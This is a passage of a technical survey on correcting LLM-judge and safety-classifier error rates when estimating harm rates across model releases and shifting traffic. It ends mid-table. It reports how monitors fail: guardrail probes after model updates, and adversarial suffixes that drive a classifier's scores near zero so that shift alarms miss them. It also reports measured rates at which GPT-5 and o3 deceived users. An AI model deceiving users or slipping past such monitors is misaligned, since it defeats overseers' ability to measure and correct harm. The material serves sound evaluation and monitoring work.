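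A further problem is that the judge may be unable to check a more capable model's answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, argue that more advanced models need stronger judges for this reason. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how badly a weaker judge can fail. Suppose a judge marks test answers by comparing them with its own, and several models get right everything that the judge does, plus some questions that it gets wrong. If each question has two possible answers, the judge marks every extra correct answer as a mistake, so it ranks the best model last. A harm judge could fail similarly when harm depends on a fact that it has wrong, such as whether a drug dose is dangerous.

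Judges can also favor strong models too much. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) had judges choose between two models' answers to math problems when only one answer was right. The judges' accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the right answer came from the model with the better overall record, but was often below 20% when it came from the weaker model. The suggested explanation is that more capable models write more convincingly, even when they are wrong.

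Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so the result did not depend directly on how often that model was wrong. On olympiad-style mathematics, all nine combinations of judge and training method were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of the drop may come from harder questions, because strong models tend to make their mistakes on those. Retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, but the developer must then measure the retrained judge's error rates again.

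### One set of error rates for two models

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler studies what happens when a developer measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and uses them to compare two models. The judge marks each answer as right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and ΔJ is J on one model's answers minus J on the other's.

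Let p_A and p_B be the shares of each model's answers that the judge accepts. If the developer applies the same error rates to both models, the specificity terms cancel when one corrected accuracy is subtracted from the other:

corrected difference = (p_A − p_B) / J

For any useful but imperfect judge, J is between 0 and 1, so dividing the raw difference by J enlarges it without changing its sign. This is correct if the judge has the same error rates on both models, because its mistakes then multiply the true difference by J. But if part of the raw difference comes from the judge having different error rates on the two models, the correction enlarges that part too, by a factor of 2.5 when J is 0.4. Fiedler shows that any method that shares error rates between models has to divide by J. Prediction-powered inference becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction if the developer reuses one model's labels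 for another.

In Fiedler's simulations, one model was 5 percentage points more accurate than the other, and the judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity. With ΔJ fixed at 0.05, the shared correction's 95% intervals contained the true difference too rarely even when J was moderate, and the bias grew as J fell. A second set of simulations held J at 0.3 for one model and increased ΔJ from zero. By the time ΔJ reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected comparison, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

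The real-data test used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models of similar accuracy. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the validation set. The shared correction used error rates from Qwen's answers alone, as if Qwen were the established model and Gemma a new one with no labeled answers.

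The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the judge. Differences are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals in brackets. PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference that relies less on the judge when its verdicts carry little information. It used labels from both models, but no more labels in total than the shared correction did.

| Subject | ΔJ | True difference | Raw difference | Shared error rates | Each model's own error rates | PPI++ |
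|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |
| Mathematics | −0.119 (−0.253 to +0.016) | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |
| Engineering | −0.104 (−0.245 to +0.038) | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 (+0.122 to +0.319) | −0.073 (−0.291 to +0.122) | +0.044 (−0.049 to +0.133) |
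| Law | −0.042 (−0.152 to +0.071) | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 (−0.071 to +0.374) | −0.130 (−0.457 to +0.245) | +0.011 (−0.077 to +0.103) |

In biology, Gemma was about 5 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 75% of Gemma's right answers and 65% of its wrong ones, for a J of 0.094. For Qwen it accepted 99% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones, for a J of 0.382. Dividing the raw difference in acceptance rates, −0.127, by Qwen's J gives the corrected difference of −0.33. The judge accepted 70% of Gemma's answers overall, and the shared correction converted that to an estimated accuracy of 24%, when Gemma's true accuracy was 77%.

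The discussion of this case mentions especially low specificity for Gemma, but the detailed results show that most of the gap is in sensitivity. A judge's preference for its own model family does not explain the gap, because the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted a smaller share of right answers from Gemma 3 than from Qwen (75% against 98%). Its shared correction also had the wrong sign.

In biology, the interval for ΔJ was clearly below zero, which was a warning that J differed between the models. In mathematics, there was no such warning because the interval included zero with both judges, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically equal. An interval that includes zero does not show that J is the same for both models, particularly when it is as wide as these.

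ΔJ can also hide differences in sensitivity or specificity. In mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 6 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen, and the interval for that difference (−0.099 to −0.021) excluded zero. In engineering, its specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma, and that interval also excluded zero, but slightly higher sensitivity partly offset this difference in ΔJ.

Ameur and colleagues found a similar failure with four partly simulated agents. The correction used the exact average error rates for its validation data, so those rates had no sampling error. Its 95% intervals still contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and in 250 runs it never ranked the four agents correctly.

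Labelling outputs from each model fixed some of these problems. In Fiedler's biology case, measuring Gemma's error rates separately removed the confident wrong answer, but J was so low that the new interval covered almost every possible result. The PPI++ estimates had the right direction but were too high. Across both judges and two labelling budgets, three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology excluded the true difference, while all of those for the other three subjects contained it.

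When the judge is poor, PPI++ relies on the labelled answers instead. This helps less when harm is rare, because a random sample as small as the biology validation set (about 240 questions) would probably contain no harmful outputs.

Fiedler tested correctness rather than harm, on two small models, and J was never above 0.67. The size of these errors is therefore weak evidence of how large a good harm judge's errors would be on a leading company's model. The algebra still applies, but when harm is rare, errors in specificity matter far more than errors in sensitivity. In Fiedler's biology and mathematics results, errors in sensitivity mattered more because the two models were right about three quarters of the time.

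ΔJ is a weak check for harm judges because it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. Suppose a judge flags the new model's outputs one percentage point more often than the old model's, in both the harmful and the harmless class. ΔJ is zero, but if J is 0.9, the old error rates make the corrected harm rate 1.1 percentage points too high, which is more than five times a true rate of 0.2%. A developer who measures harm should compare the judge's specificity on the two models' outputs separately from its sensitivity.

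### What reuse saves

The main argument for reusing old error rates is that it avoids the cost of having people label outputs from every new release and find enough harmful ones each time to measure sensitivity. Collot and colleagues offer some support for assuming that a judge's quality carries over. They argue that developers should choose judges by Youden's J, or equivalently by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Unlike plain accuracy or F1, these measures don't depend on how common harm is in the validation set.

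Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, whose task was to rank five models by violation rate. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for the task 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. That is a good reason to prefer J when choosing a judge. But the simulation gave each judge the same error rates on all five models, an assumption they acknowledge. J still depends on the case mix, which a new model can change.

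Dorner and colleagues show why developers find it hard to save labels without reuse. They consider methods that estimate a judge's bias afresh for each model, using a random sample of labelled outputs and any number of the judge's verdicts. The judge's verdicts can make n labels worth at most this many:

n / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels. If the judge agrees with the reference labels no more often than the model does its task correctly, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels. In experiments with 2024 models, the gain was usually below that limit, except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

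The limit can apply to estimates of harm even when the judge's agreement rate is high. In the running example, 99.8% of the model's outputs are harmless, while the judge agrees with the reference labels on 99.75%. The judge's ρ² is about 0.30, so 1,000 randomly sampled labels plus unlimited judge verdicts estimate the harm rate about as precisely as 1,430 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings in labels are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and that choosing more cleverly which outputs to label may help a little.

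Running the judge repeatedly on the same output cannot replace labels either. Ameur and colleagues point out that taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts pushes the judge's accuracy on each kind of case further from 50%. If a judge flags a certain kind of harmful output 40% of the time, a majority vote over many runs will almost never flag it. The bias from reusing old error rates can therefore grow or shrink.

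Reusing error rates avoids the limit only by assuming that they have not changed. Fiedler replies that a developer has to measure ΔJ before relying on that assumption, which requires labelled outputs from both models and so reduces the number of labels saved. Once a judge's error rates have proved stable across a set of models, the developer can share them among those models in later evaluations. But a new release is outside that set. Stable error rates across earlier releases make it more plausible that the rates will hold for the new one, and could help to set a prior for them, but do not establish that they will hold.

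Some evaluators already measure their judge's error rates separately for each model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares its automated judge with human labels on 600 responses and gives false-positive and false-negative rates for each model under test, although it calls the breakdown preliminary. Such checks are worthwhile, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that judges' accuracy differed between models. However, 600 labels split by model and by class can reveal only large differences.

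When harm is rare, a specificity error of only 0.018 percentage points matters, because it is enough to shift a harm rate of 0.2% by a tenth, as calculated earlier. A developer would need about 230,000 labelled harmless outputs from the new model to measure the running example's false-positive rate of 0.195% to within 0.018 points with 95% confidence. A few hundred labels are therefore too few to show that reusing the old error rates is safe, although they can show that it is unsafe.

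### When the update changes the judge

Some judges, such as guardrail probes, classify prompts using the internal activations of the model they monitor. Updating the model changes those activations, so an unchanged probe can give a different verdict on the same prompt. The update then changes d(x), whereas a new model's writing style changes the case mix.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how probes' false-positive rates changed across 16 updates to public models. They trained probes on the earlier version of each model, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran the same probes and thresholds on the later version. In the first group of nine comparisons, most of the updates turned a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled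 in eight of the nine. In the second group of nine, most of the updates were to models that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two comparisons, fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value in one, and changed less in the other six. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the contrast.

The largest rise in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the rise. The chance that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one fell by only 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in any of the 18 comparisons.

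Even the mild changes are too large to ignore when estimating a harm rate. Suppose 0.2% of prompts are harmful. After the Mistral update, correcting with the old error rates would give an estimate of about 37%. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised the false-positive rate by only about 17%, which Shire and Kim do not count as damage, but the estimate would still be about 0.44%, more than double the true rate.

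These probes classify prompts, so the developer can measure the new false-positive rate without new labels by running the same harmless prompts through the updated model. When Shire and Kim used stored harmless prompts to reset the thresholds in the first group, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine comparisons. This doesn't work for a judge of outputs, because a new model writes new answers to the old prompts, and nobody has labelled them.

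## Re-estimating error rates for the traffic being measured

A developer who suspects that a judge's old error rates no longer apply can re-estimate them for the new traffic. The easiest methods make better use of labels the developer already has, but the more reliable ones require people to label some of the new traffic.

### Correcting each kind of traffic separately

Suppose the developer in the running example has measured the judge's error rates separately for ordinary and sensitive topics and wants overall figures for deployment traffic. Overall specificity is the average of the two groups' specificities, weighted by each group's share of harmless outputs. When harm is rare, these shares are almost the same as each group's share of all outputs, which the developer can count without labels. Weighting by share of all outputs gives a false-positive rate of 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.198%,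 and the true figure is 0.195%.

Overall sensitivity is an average across kinds of traffic, weighted by each kind's share of the harmful outputs, which the developer cannot count. Sensitive topics make up 2% of the traffic but 30% of the harmful outputs. To calculate the 30%, the developer would need the harm rate for each kind of traffic, which is what it is trying to measure. If it weights by share of traffic instead, it gets a sensitivity of 0.608 rather than the true 0.717, and a corrected harm rate of 0.23% rather than 0.20%.

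The developer can avoid this problem by never computing an overall sensitivity. Write qₖ for the share of traffic in group k (statisticians call such groups strata) and pₖ for the judge's flagged rate in that group. The developer applies the Rogan–Gladen correction within each group and adds up the results, weighted by traffic:

θ = Σ qₖ · (pₖ + Spₖ − 1) / (Seₖ + Spₖ − 1)

In the running example, correcting each group separately gives harm rates of 0.143% for ordinary topics and 3% for sensitive ones, which combine to the true 0.2%, as calculated earlier. The method still works when the mix of topics changes. If sensitive topics grow from 2% to 10% of the traffic, the ordinary correction gives 1.05%, but correcting each group separately gives the true rate of 0.43%.

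Topic is a natural way to divide chatbot traffic. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025 for signs that the AI might be disempowering its users, for example by distorting their view of reality. Technical subjects such as software development made up about 40% of the conversations but carried very little of this risk, while the riskiest subjects made up a smaller share.

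The method works only if the error rates are stable within each group. If harm in ordinary traffic became harder to see, and the judge's sensitivity there fell from 60% to 40%, the developer would report a harm rate of 0.15% instead of 0.2%. Such changes could easily happen in a group as broad as "ordinary topics", which includes both coding and travel advice.

The validation set must also contain harmful and harmless outputs from every group. If people start using the chatbot in a language missing from the validation set, the developer has no error rates for that part of the traffic. Dividing the traffic into smaller groups makes stable error rates within each group more plausible, but leaves fewer labels per group.

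Some groups need far more labels than others. Suppose the developer wants uncertainty about each group's specificity to add no more than 0.02 percentage points to the standard error of the harm rate. If the developer labels randomly chosen harmless outputs, this takes about 500 labels for sensitive topics but about 67,000 for ordinary traffic. Ordinary traffic is 98% of the total, so even a tiny error in its false-positive rate affects the estimated harm rate.

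### Weighting by several features at once

Topic, length, language and writing style may all affect a judge's error rates, but a developer who divides traffic by all of them will soon have groups with no labelled examples. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they use a test's error rates from another study. Ross, Cole and colleagues (2024) explain in *Leveraging External Validation Data* that sensitivity and specificity do not carry over directly if they depend on a characteristic that is distributed differently in the two study populations.

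As a remedy, they propose either standardising by the characteristic, as the group-by-group correction does with topic, or modelling the outcome in successive steps. They illustrate both methods on the risk of preterm birth and the effect of a mother's HIV infection on that risk. Standardising can bias a causal estimate in some situations where modelling does not, which might matter to a developer who wants to know whether a new safety measure reduced harm.

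Another option is to weight the labelled validation outputs so that together they resemble the traffic. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* describes how medical researchers do this. They combine data on study participants and people from the target population, train a model to predict which group each person came from, and give more weight to participants who resemble the target population. A developer could do the same with validation outputs and deployment traffic.

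Weighting can fail on a validation set with added harmful outputs. The curated set in the running example has 200 harmful outputs, 80% of them on sensitive topics, and 500 harmless ones, half of them on sensitive topics. The developer weights these 700 outputs so that sensitive topics count for 2% of the total, as they do in the traffic. The corrected harm rate improves from −2.5% to 0.27%, which is still about a third too high. The weighted set matches the traffic's mix of topics overall but not among the harmful outputs, where sensitive topics account for only 5% of the weight, compared with 30% in the traffic.

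Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine weighting with a prediction model. Their method estimates the average human rating of the traffic directly, without first estimating sensitivity and specificity:

estimate = average of μ over the traffic + average of α·(Y − μ) over the labelled outputs

Here Y is a human rating, and μ is a model's prediction of that rating from the content, the rater's characteristics and an AI judge's rating. The weight α is larger for labelled outputs that are common in the traffic, and for those that human raters often leave unrated. The second term averages out to zero if the predictions are right on average for each kind of output, whatever the weights, and it removes the predictions' average error if the weights are right. The estimate can still be accurate when either the predictions or the weights are wrong, which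 is why statisticians call it doubly robust. More precisely, the product of the errors in the predictions and the weights must shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size, so it can also be enough for both to be moderately good.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which the labelled sample differed from the target. The first was fully synthetic. The second used 1,000 real conversations from PRISM, with GPT-5 rating helpfulness in place of humans. Its labelled sample came from conversations on controversial topics, and its target was unguided conversation. The third, DICES, had 300 conversations, each with 25 human ratings of harmfulness. Its labelled sample contained conversations with one type of harm, and its target contained conversations with several.

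The table shows how often each method's 95% interval contained the true average rating at different levels of mismatch and AI rating quality. RePPI is another version of prediction-powered inference and, like PPI++, assumes the labelled sample is random.

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
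| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The last method is clearly the best, but its intervals still missed the true value 14% of the time on DICES, nearly three times as often as they should. On PRISM and DICES, the intervals were reliable only when the mismatch was moderate and the AI ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ratings. Real models had lower correlations on DICES, from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5, although several gave about the same coverage as simulated ratings with a correlation of 0.6.

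All three tests estimated an average rating on a scale, which is much easier than estimating how often a rare event occurs. A developer measuring a harm rate of 0.2% needs an estimate that is accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

The method also relies on two assumptions that a developer's validation set can easily violate. Every kind of output in the traffic must have some chance of appearing in the labelled set, and outputs with the same measured features must be equally likely to be harmful in the labelled set and in the traffic. Adding harmful outputs to a validation set breaks the second assumption unless the features almost determine whether an output is harmful. In the curated set above, 40 of the 290 ordinary outputs are harmful because the developer added them. If topic were the only feature, weighting those labels to match the traffic would give a harm rate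 of 14%.

Using many more features can instead make the weights useless. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) calculated weights for four safety classifiers from each one's internal representation of the prompts, which has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. For three of the four, the weighting model separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old prompt the same minimum weight. Equal weights leave the estimate unchanged, and the software gave no warning. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions restored useful weights for the two largest classifiers on the one kind of shift where Leong tried this. A developer who uses this method should check the weights before trusting the result.

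### Labelling a sample of the new traffic

The most reliable remedy is to label some of the deployment traffic. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, a paper on measurement error in medical records, makes the same distinction between internal and external validation. Researchers who validate on a random sample of the patients under study can reasonably expect its error rates to apply to the rest, but those who use a separate group have to check for differences that affect the errors.

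To estimate a judge's error rates on real traffic, a developer needs a random sample of conversations from that traffic. OpenAI's "production benchmarks" are conversations representative of difficult examples from real traffic. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warns that failure rates on these benchmarks do not represent average traffic, because it built them around cases that its models were handling badly. A judge's error rates on them would not represent average traffic either.

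The simplest design is a random audit, in which people label outputs drawn at random from the traffic. At a harm rate of 0.2%, 10,000 labeled outputs will include about 20 harmful ones. The judge will have flagged about 14 of these, which is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 48% to 85%. The share of labeled outputs that are harmful is an unbiased estimate of the harm rate, and the developer can calculate it without knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.12% to 0.31%.

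The developer can do better by using the judge's verdicts to choose what people label. Among a million outputs in the running example, the judge flags 3,383, of which 1,434 are harmful. It leaves 996,617 unflagged, of which 566 are harmful. Suppose people label 1,000 random flagged outputs and 9,000 random unflagged ones. They will find about 424 harmful outputs in the first group and 5 in the second. The developer then weights each group's harm rate by its share of traffic:

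0.338% × 42.4% + 99.66% × 0.057% = 0.2%

With this design, the developer needs few labels to measure the false-positive rate. The judge has labelled all the traffic, so the developer knows the flagged rate almost exactly and only has to estimate the share of flags that are wrong. Around 330 labelled flags are enough to estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.018 percentage points with 95% confidence. Labelling harmless outputs at random would take about 230,000 labels to reach the same precision, as calculated earlier.

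Estimating sensitivity still takes many labels, because no such shortcut exists for the harmful outputs that the judge misses. About one in 1,760 unflagged outputs is harmful, so finding 20 misses by random sampling takes about 35,000 labels. With the five misses in the 9,000 labels above, the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, and the harm rate from 0.16% to 0.27%.

A developer who labelled only flagged outputs would find none of the 566 harmful outputs per million that the judge misses. If harmful outputs became harder to recognise and the judge began to miss half of them, the developer would see fewer flags and might conclude that the model had become safer.

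If the judge produces a score, the developer can search the unflagged outputs more efficiently. Suppose half of the missed harm is in the 1% of unflagged outputs with the highest scores. The table compares four ways of allocating 10,000 labels, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Outputs that people label | Harmful outputs found | Of these, missed by the judge | Standard error of the harm rate |
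|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 20 | 6 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 flagged, 9,000 unflagged | 429 | 5 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 flagged, 800 high-scoring unflagged, 8,200 other unflagged | 449 | 25 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 flagged | 4,240 | 0 | Cannot be estimated |

The third design roughly halves the standard error, which would otherwise require labeling four times as many randomly sampled outputs. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from harmful outputs that the judge scores low, and its scores don't help find them. Scores from a different model may help, as long as the two models don't miss the same kinds of outputs.

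Labellers' mistakes can still distort the results when harm is rare, but it takes little work for a second reviewer to check every output that the first one labels harmful. Labellers' refusals to rate outputs are harder to correct for. Guerdan and colleagues point out that crowdworkers often decline to rate disturbing material. If labellers skip a third of the harmful outputs and few of the harmless ones, the measured harm rate will be about a third too low.

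Pinterest samples and labels its traffic in this way every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had been running for over a year. It measures the share of all views that go to content breaking a given policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking items some chance of selection. A language model labels the sample, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, and the system weights each label by one over the item's chance of selection.

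The risk score affects which items enter the sample but not what counts as a violation, so a worse score makes the estimate noisier but not biased. Using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. But favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, sampling by the fourth power of the score made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the score itself, because the few low-scoring violations in the sample then had very large weights.

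Pinterest uses a language model as the judge and re-estimates its error rates by sending a random part of the daily sample to human reviewers. Dobi and colleagues explain that an ordinary validation set would give the wrong rates if the judge's errors are related to an item's risk or popularity. Drawing the human-labelled items by the same method as the main sample avoids this problem.

Pinterest reports the uncorrected rate by default. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the language model and human reviewers nears the smallest change the system can detect. For a rare violation, the first condition is met when about a tenth of the flags are wrong, which can be checked by labelling a few hundred flags. But an uncorrected rate leaves out the violations the judge misses. If few flags are wrong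 and the judge catches 80% of violations, the reported rate will be up to 20% too low.

### What a shift alarm shows

Because labelling is expensive, a developer may want a signal that the old error rates need checking. Leong tested monitors that need no labels and raise an alarm when the distribution of a safety classifier's scores changes. The main monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

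The test covered four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased harmful prompts, Singlish prompts and prompts with adversarial suffixes. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 changed ones. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream without a switch. With the shorter window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the switch on average. False alarms occurred on 2% to 9.5% of the unchanged streams, depending on the classifier.

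These results do not show that the monitor can detect a change in sensitivity or specificity. The prompts before the switch were harmless and most of those after it were harmful, so the harm rate itself jumped. Leong says the test measures whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

In the running example, two different changes would raise the flagged rate from 0.34% to 0.95%. The harm rate could rise fivefold, to 1.05%, with the same case mix, and the old correction would still be right. Or sensitive topics could grow from 2% to 10% of traffic, which would raise the harm rate only to 0.43% but triple the false-positive rate. A monitor of the flagged rate would raise the same alarm in both cases, so the developer would need to track the mix of topics or label some outputs to tell them apart.

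Harmless changes in traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong ran one classifier on a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

A monitor's failure to raise an alarm is even less informative. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that an attacker's program had optimised to fool one of the classifiers. The classifier gave most of them scores close to zero, like those of harmless prompts, and the monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. The scores looked normal because the classifier's sensitivity had collapsed on these prompts.

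Rare harm makes the problem worse. The main monitor detected changed prompts 80% of the time only when they made up at least 20% of the stream. In a simulation, a method that adds up small deviations over a longer period reached the same detection rate when they made up 4%, but its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic was about 7% in one experiment and 100% in another. In the running example, only 0.2% of outputs are harmful, so if the judge's sensitivity fell from 72% to 50%, the flagged rate would fall by 0.04 percentage points.

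An alarm is therefore a good reason to label new outputs, but a developer should also label some on a regular schedule. When Pinterest's system reports a suspicious rise, it labels the same items again and sends the most influential violations to experts. These checks can expose false positives, but only the regular human-labelled sample would reveal a fall in sensitivity.

### Published harm rates from real traffic

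Few companies publish both a harm rate from real traffic and the error rates of the judge used to measure it. OpenAI published both for deception in the GPT-5 system card. It ran a monitor over the chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) in conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, and about 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, the monitor's sensitivity was 84%, and 81% of its flags were correct.

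The second of those percentages depends on how common deception was in the internal dataset. If half of the conversations were deceptive, the two figures imply a false-positive rate of about 20%, and correcting GPT-5's flagged rate with it would give an estimated deception rate of −27%. The monitor flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, so its real false-positive rate on that traffic cannot have been much above 2.1%. Either deceptive conversations made up less than about a tenth of the internal dataset, or its harmless conversations were harder to judge than ordinary ones.

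The choice of what to carry over also affects the comparison between the models. If 81% of flags were correct on both models' traffic and sensitivity was 84%, the true rates would be 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5, a fall of 56%, the same as in the raw rates. If instead the monitor had the same false-positive rate on both models, and 81% of its flags were correct for o3, the true rate for GPT-5 would be 1.4%, a fall of 70%, and only 55% of the flags on GPT-5's traffic would be correct.

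Under both assumptions, GPT-5 deceived users less often than o3, although this could still be wrong if the monitor was much less sensitive to GPT-5's deception. The size of the drop is less certain. Labelling a few hundred flagged responses from each model would show which assumption is more accurate. Checking sensitivity would also be practical, because deception is much more common than the harm in the running example. If GPT-5's true deception rate was 1.4%, about 11 of every 5,000 unflagged responses would be deceptive.

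The rates that Williams and colleagues report for later GPT-5 models are harder to assess. They reused judges that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards. Their main result is that they could forecast a new model's rates before release by having it answer prompts from old conversations. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is good evidence for the forecasting method, but it does not test the judges. The same judge produced both the forecast and the actual rate for each kind of misbehaviour, so the correlation could be just as high if the judges missed half of the harm.

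Reading the flagged outputs can reveal a new kind of false positive, as it did in a later case. The GPT-5.5 system card reports that OpenAI investigated a low score for hateful content on its production benchmarks and traced it to a group of requests to translate text containing disallowed content. OpenAI's policies allow such translations.

Pinterest's validation design is stronger than OpenAI's because its human labels come from the traffic being measured. But Pinterest keeps its violation rates and the judge's error rates for each policy confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the correction matters. Dobi and colleagues do report that, for many policies, ambiguous cases, policy interpretation and changes in the mix of topics cause more of the variation in daily rates than sampling error does.

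Williams and colleagues found similar instability in ChatGPT traffic. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the flagged rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to system prompts may explain part of this, but changes in what users ask probably contribute too. The error rates a developer measures in one week may therefore be out of date well before it releases the next model.

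## How far priors on judge accuracy should widen

A developer that cannot label the new traffic still needs a sensitivity and a specificity for the correction. It can use figures from an old validation set if it allows for how much they may have changed. One way to do this is Bayesian. The developer expresses what it knows about each figure as a probability distribution (a prior), then combines the priors with the flagged rate to get a distribution for the harm rate (a posterior).

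Priors based only on the validation counts are too narrow. In the running example, the judge flags 91.2% of the harmful outputs in the curated validation set. With 200 such outputs, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 86% to 94%, but the judge's sensitivity on deployment traffic is 71.7%. The interval accounts only for sampling error within the validation source. As *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out for a similar correction, more labels would narrow the interval, but it would still depend on the assumption that the labels represent the target data.

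### Adding the spread between settings

The remedy is to add a second source of variance to the prior:

logit Se_d ~ Normal(logit Se_v, s² + τ²)

Se_v and Se_d are the judge's sensitivities on the validation set and on deployment traffic. The logit of a share x is ln[x/(1 − x)], and using this scale keeps the resulting sensitivity between 0 and 1. The sampling error is s, where s² = 1/[m·x(1 − x)] for a share x measured on m outputs. The new term, τ, is the standard deviation of the judge's true sensitivity across settings, where a setting is any set of outputs with its own case mix. The formula for specificity is the same but uses its own τ.

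In the running example, s is 0.25. If τ is 0.8, the 95% interval for sensitivity widens to 0.67–0.98, which includes 0.717. Labelling a hundred times as many harmful outputs from the same source would narrow it only to 0.68–0.98.

The same τ would be too small for specificity. Sensitivity differs between the validation set and the traffic by 1.4 on the logit scale, but the false-positive rate differs by 2.6, falling from 2.55% to 0.195%. With 500 harmless validation outputs and a τ of 0.8, the interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.5% to 12% and misses the true value. The interval would include it only with a τ of about 1.3 or more. The developer could notice that the interval is wrong without new labels, because the flagged rate shows that the false-positive rate on the traffic is at most 0.34%, which is below the whole interval.

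### The Santa Clara antibody survey

The best-known example of this method comes from a COVID-19 antibody survey. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. They first estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. Critics objected that many of the 50 positives could be false.

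Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the Santa Clara survey. The survey team's second report had pooled 13 studies of the test's specificity, and separately three of its sensitivity, as if the test performed identically in every study. But its specificity seems to have varied, since one study found no false positives in 1,102 samples and another found four in 150 (Gelman and Vehtari 2022, *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*). Gelman and Carpenter therefore let both error rates vary from study to study and treated Santa Clara as one more study, with error rates drawn from the same distributions.

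Their pooled analysis used data from the survey's first report, which had far fewer specificity tests. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (Gelman, 2020), an earlier version of the work, used the second report's data for all three analyses below, so its column gives the cleaner comparison. The figures are 95% intervals for the share of people infected.

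| Assumption about the test | Gelman | Gelman and Carpenter |
|---|---|---|
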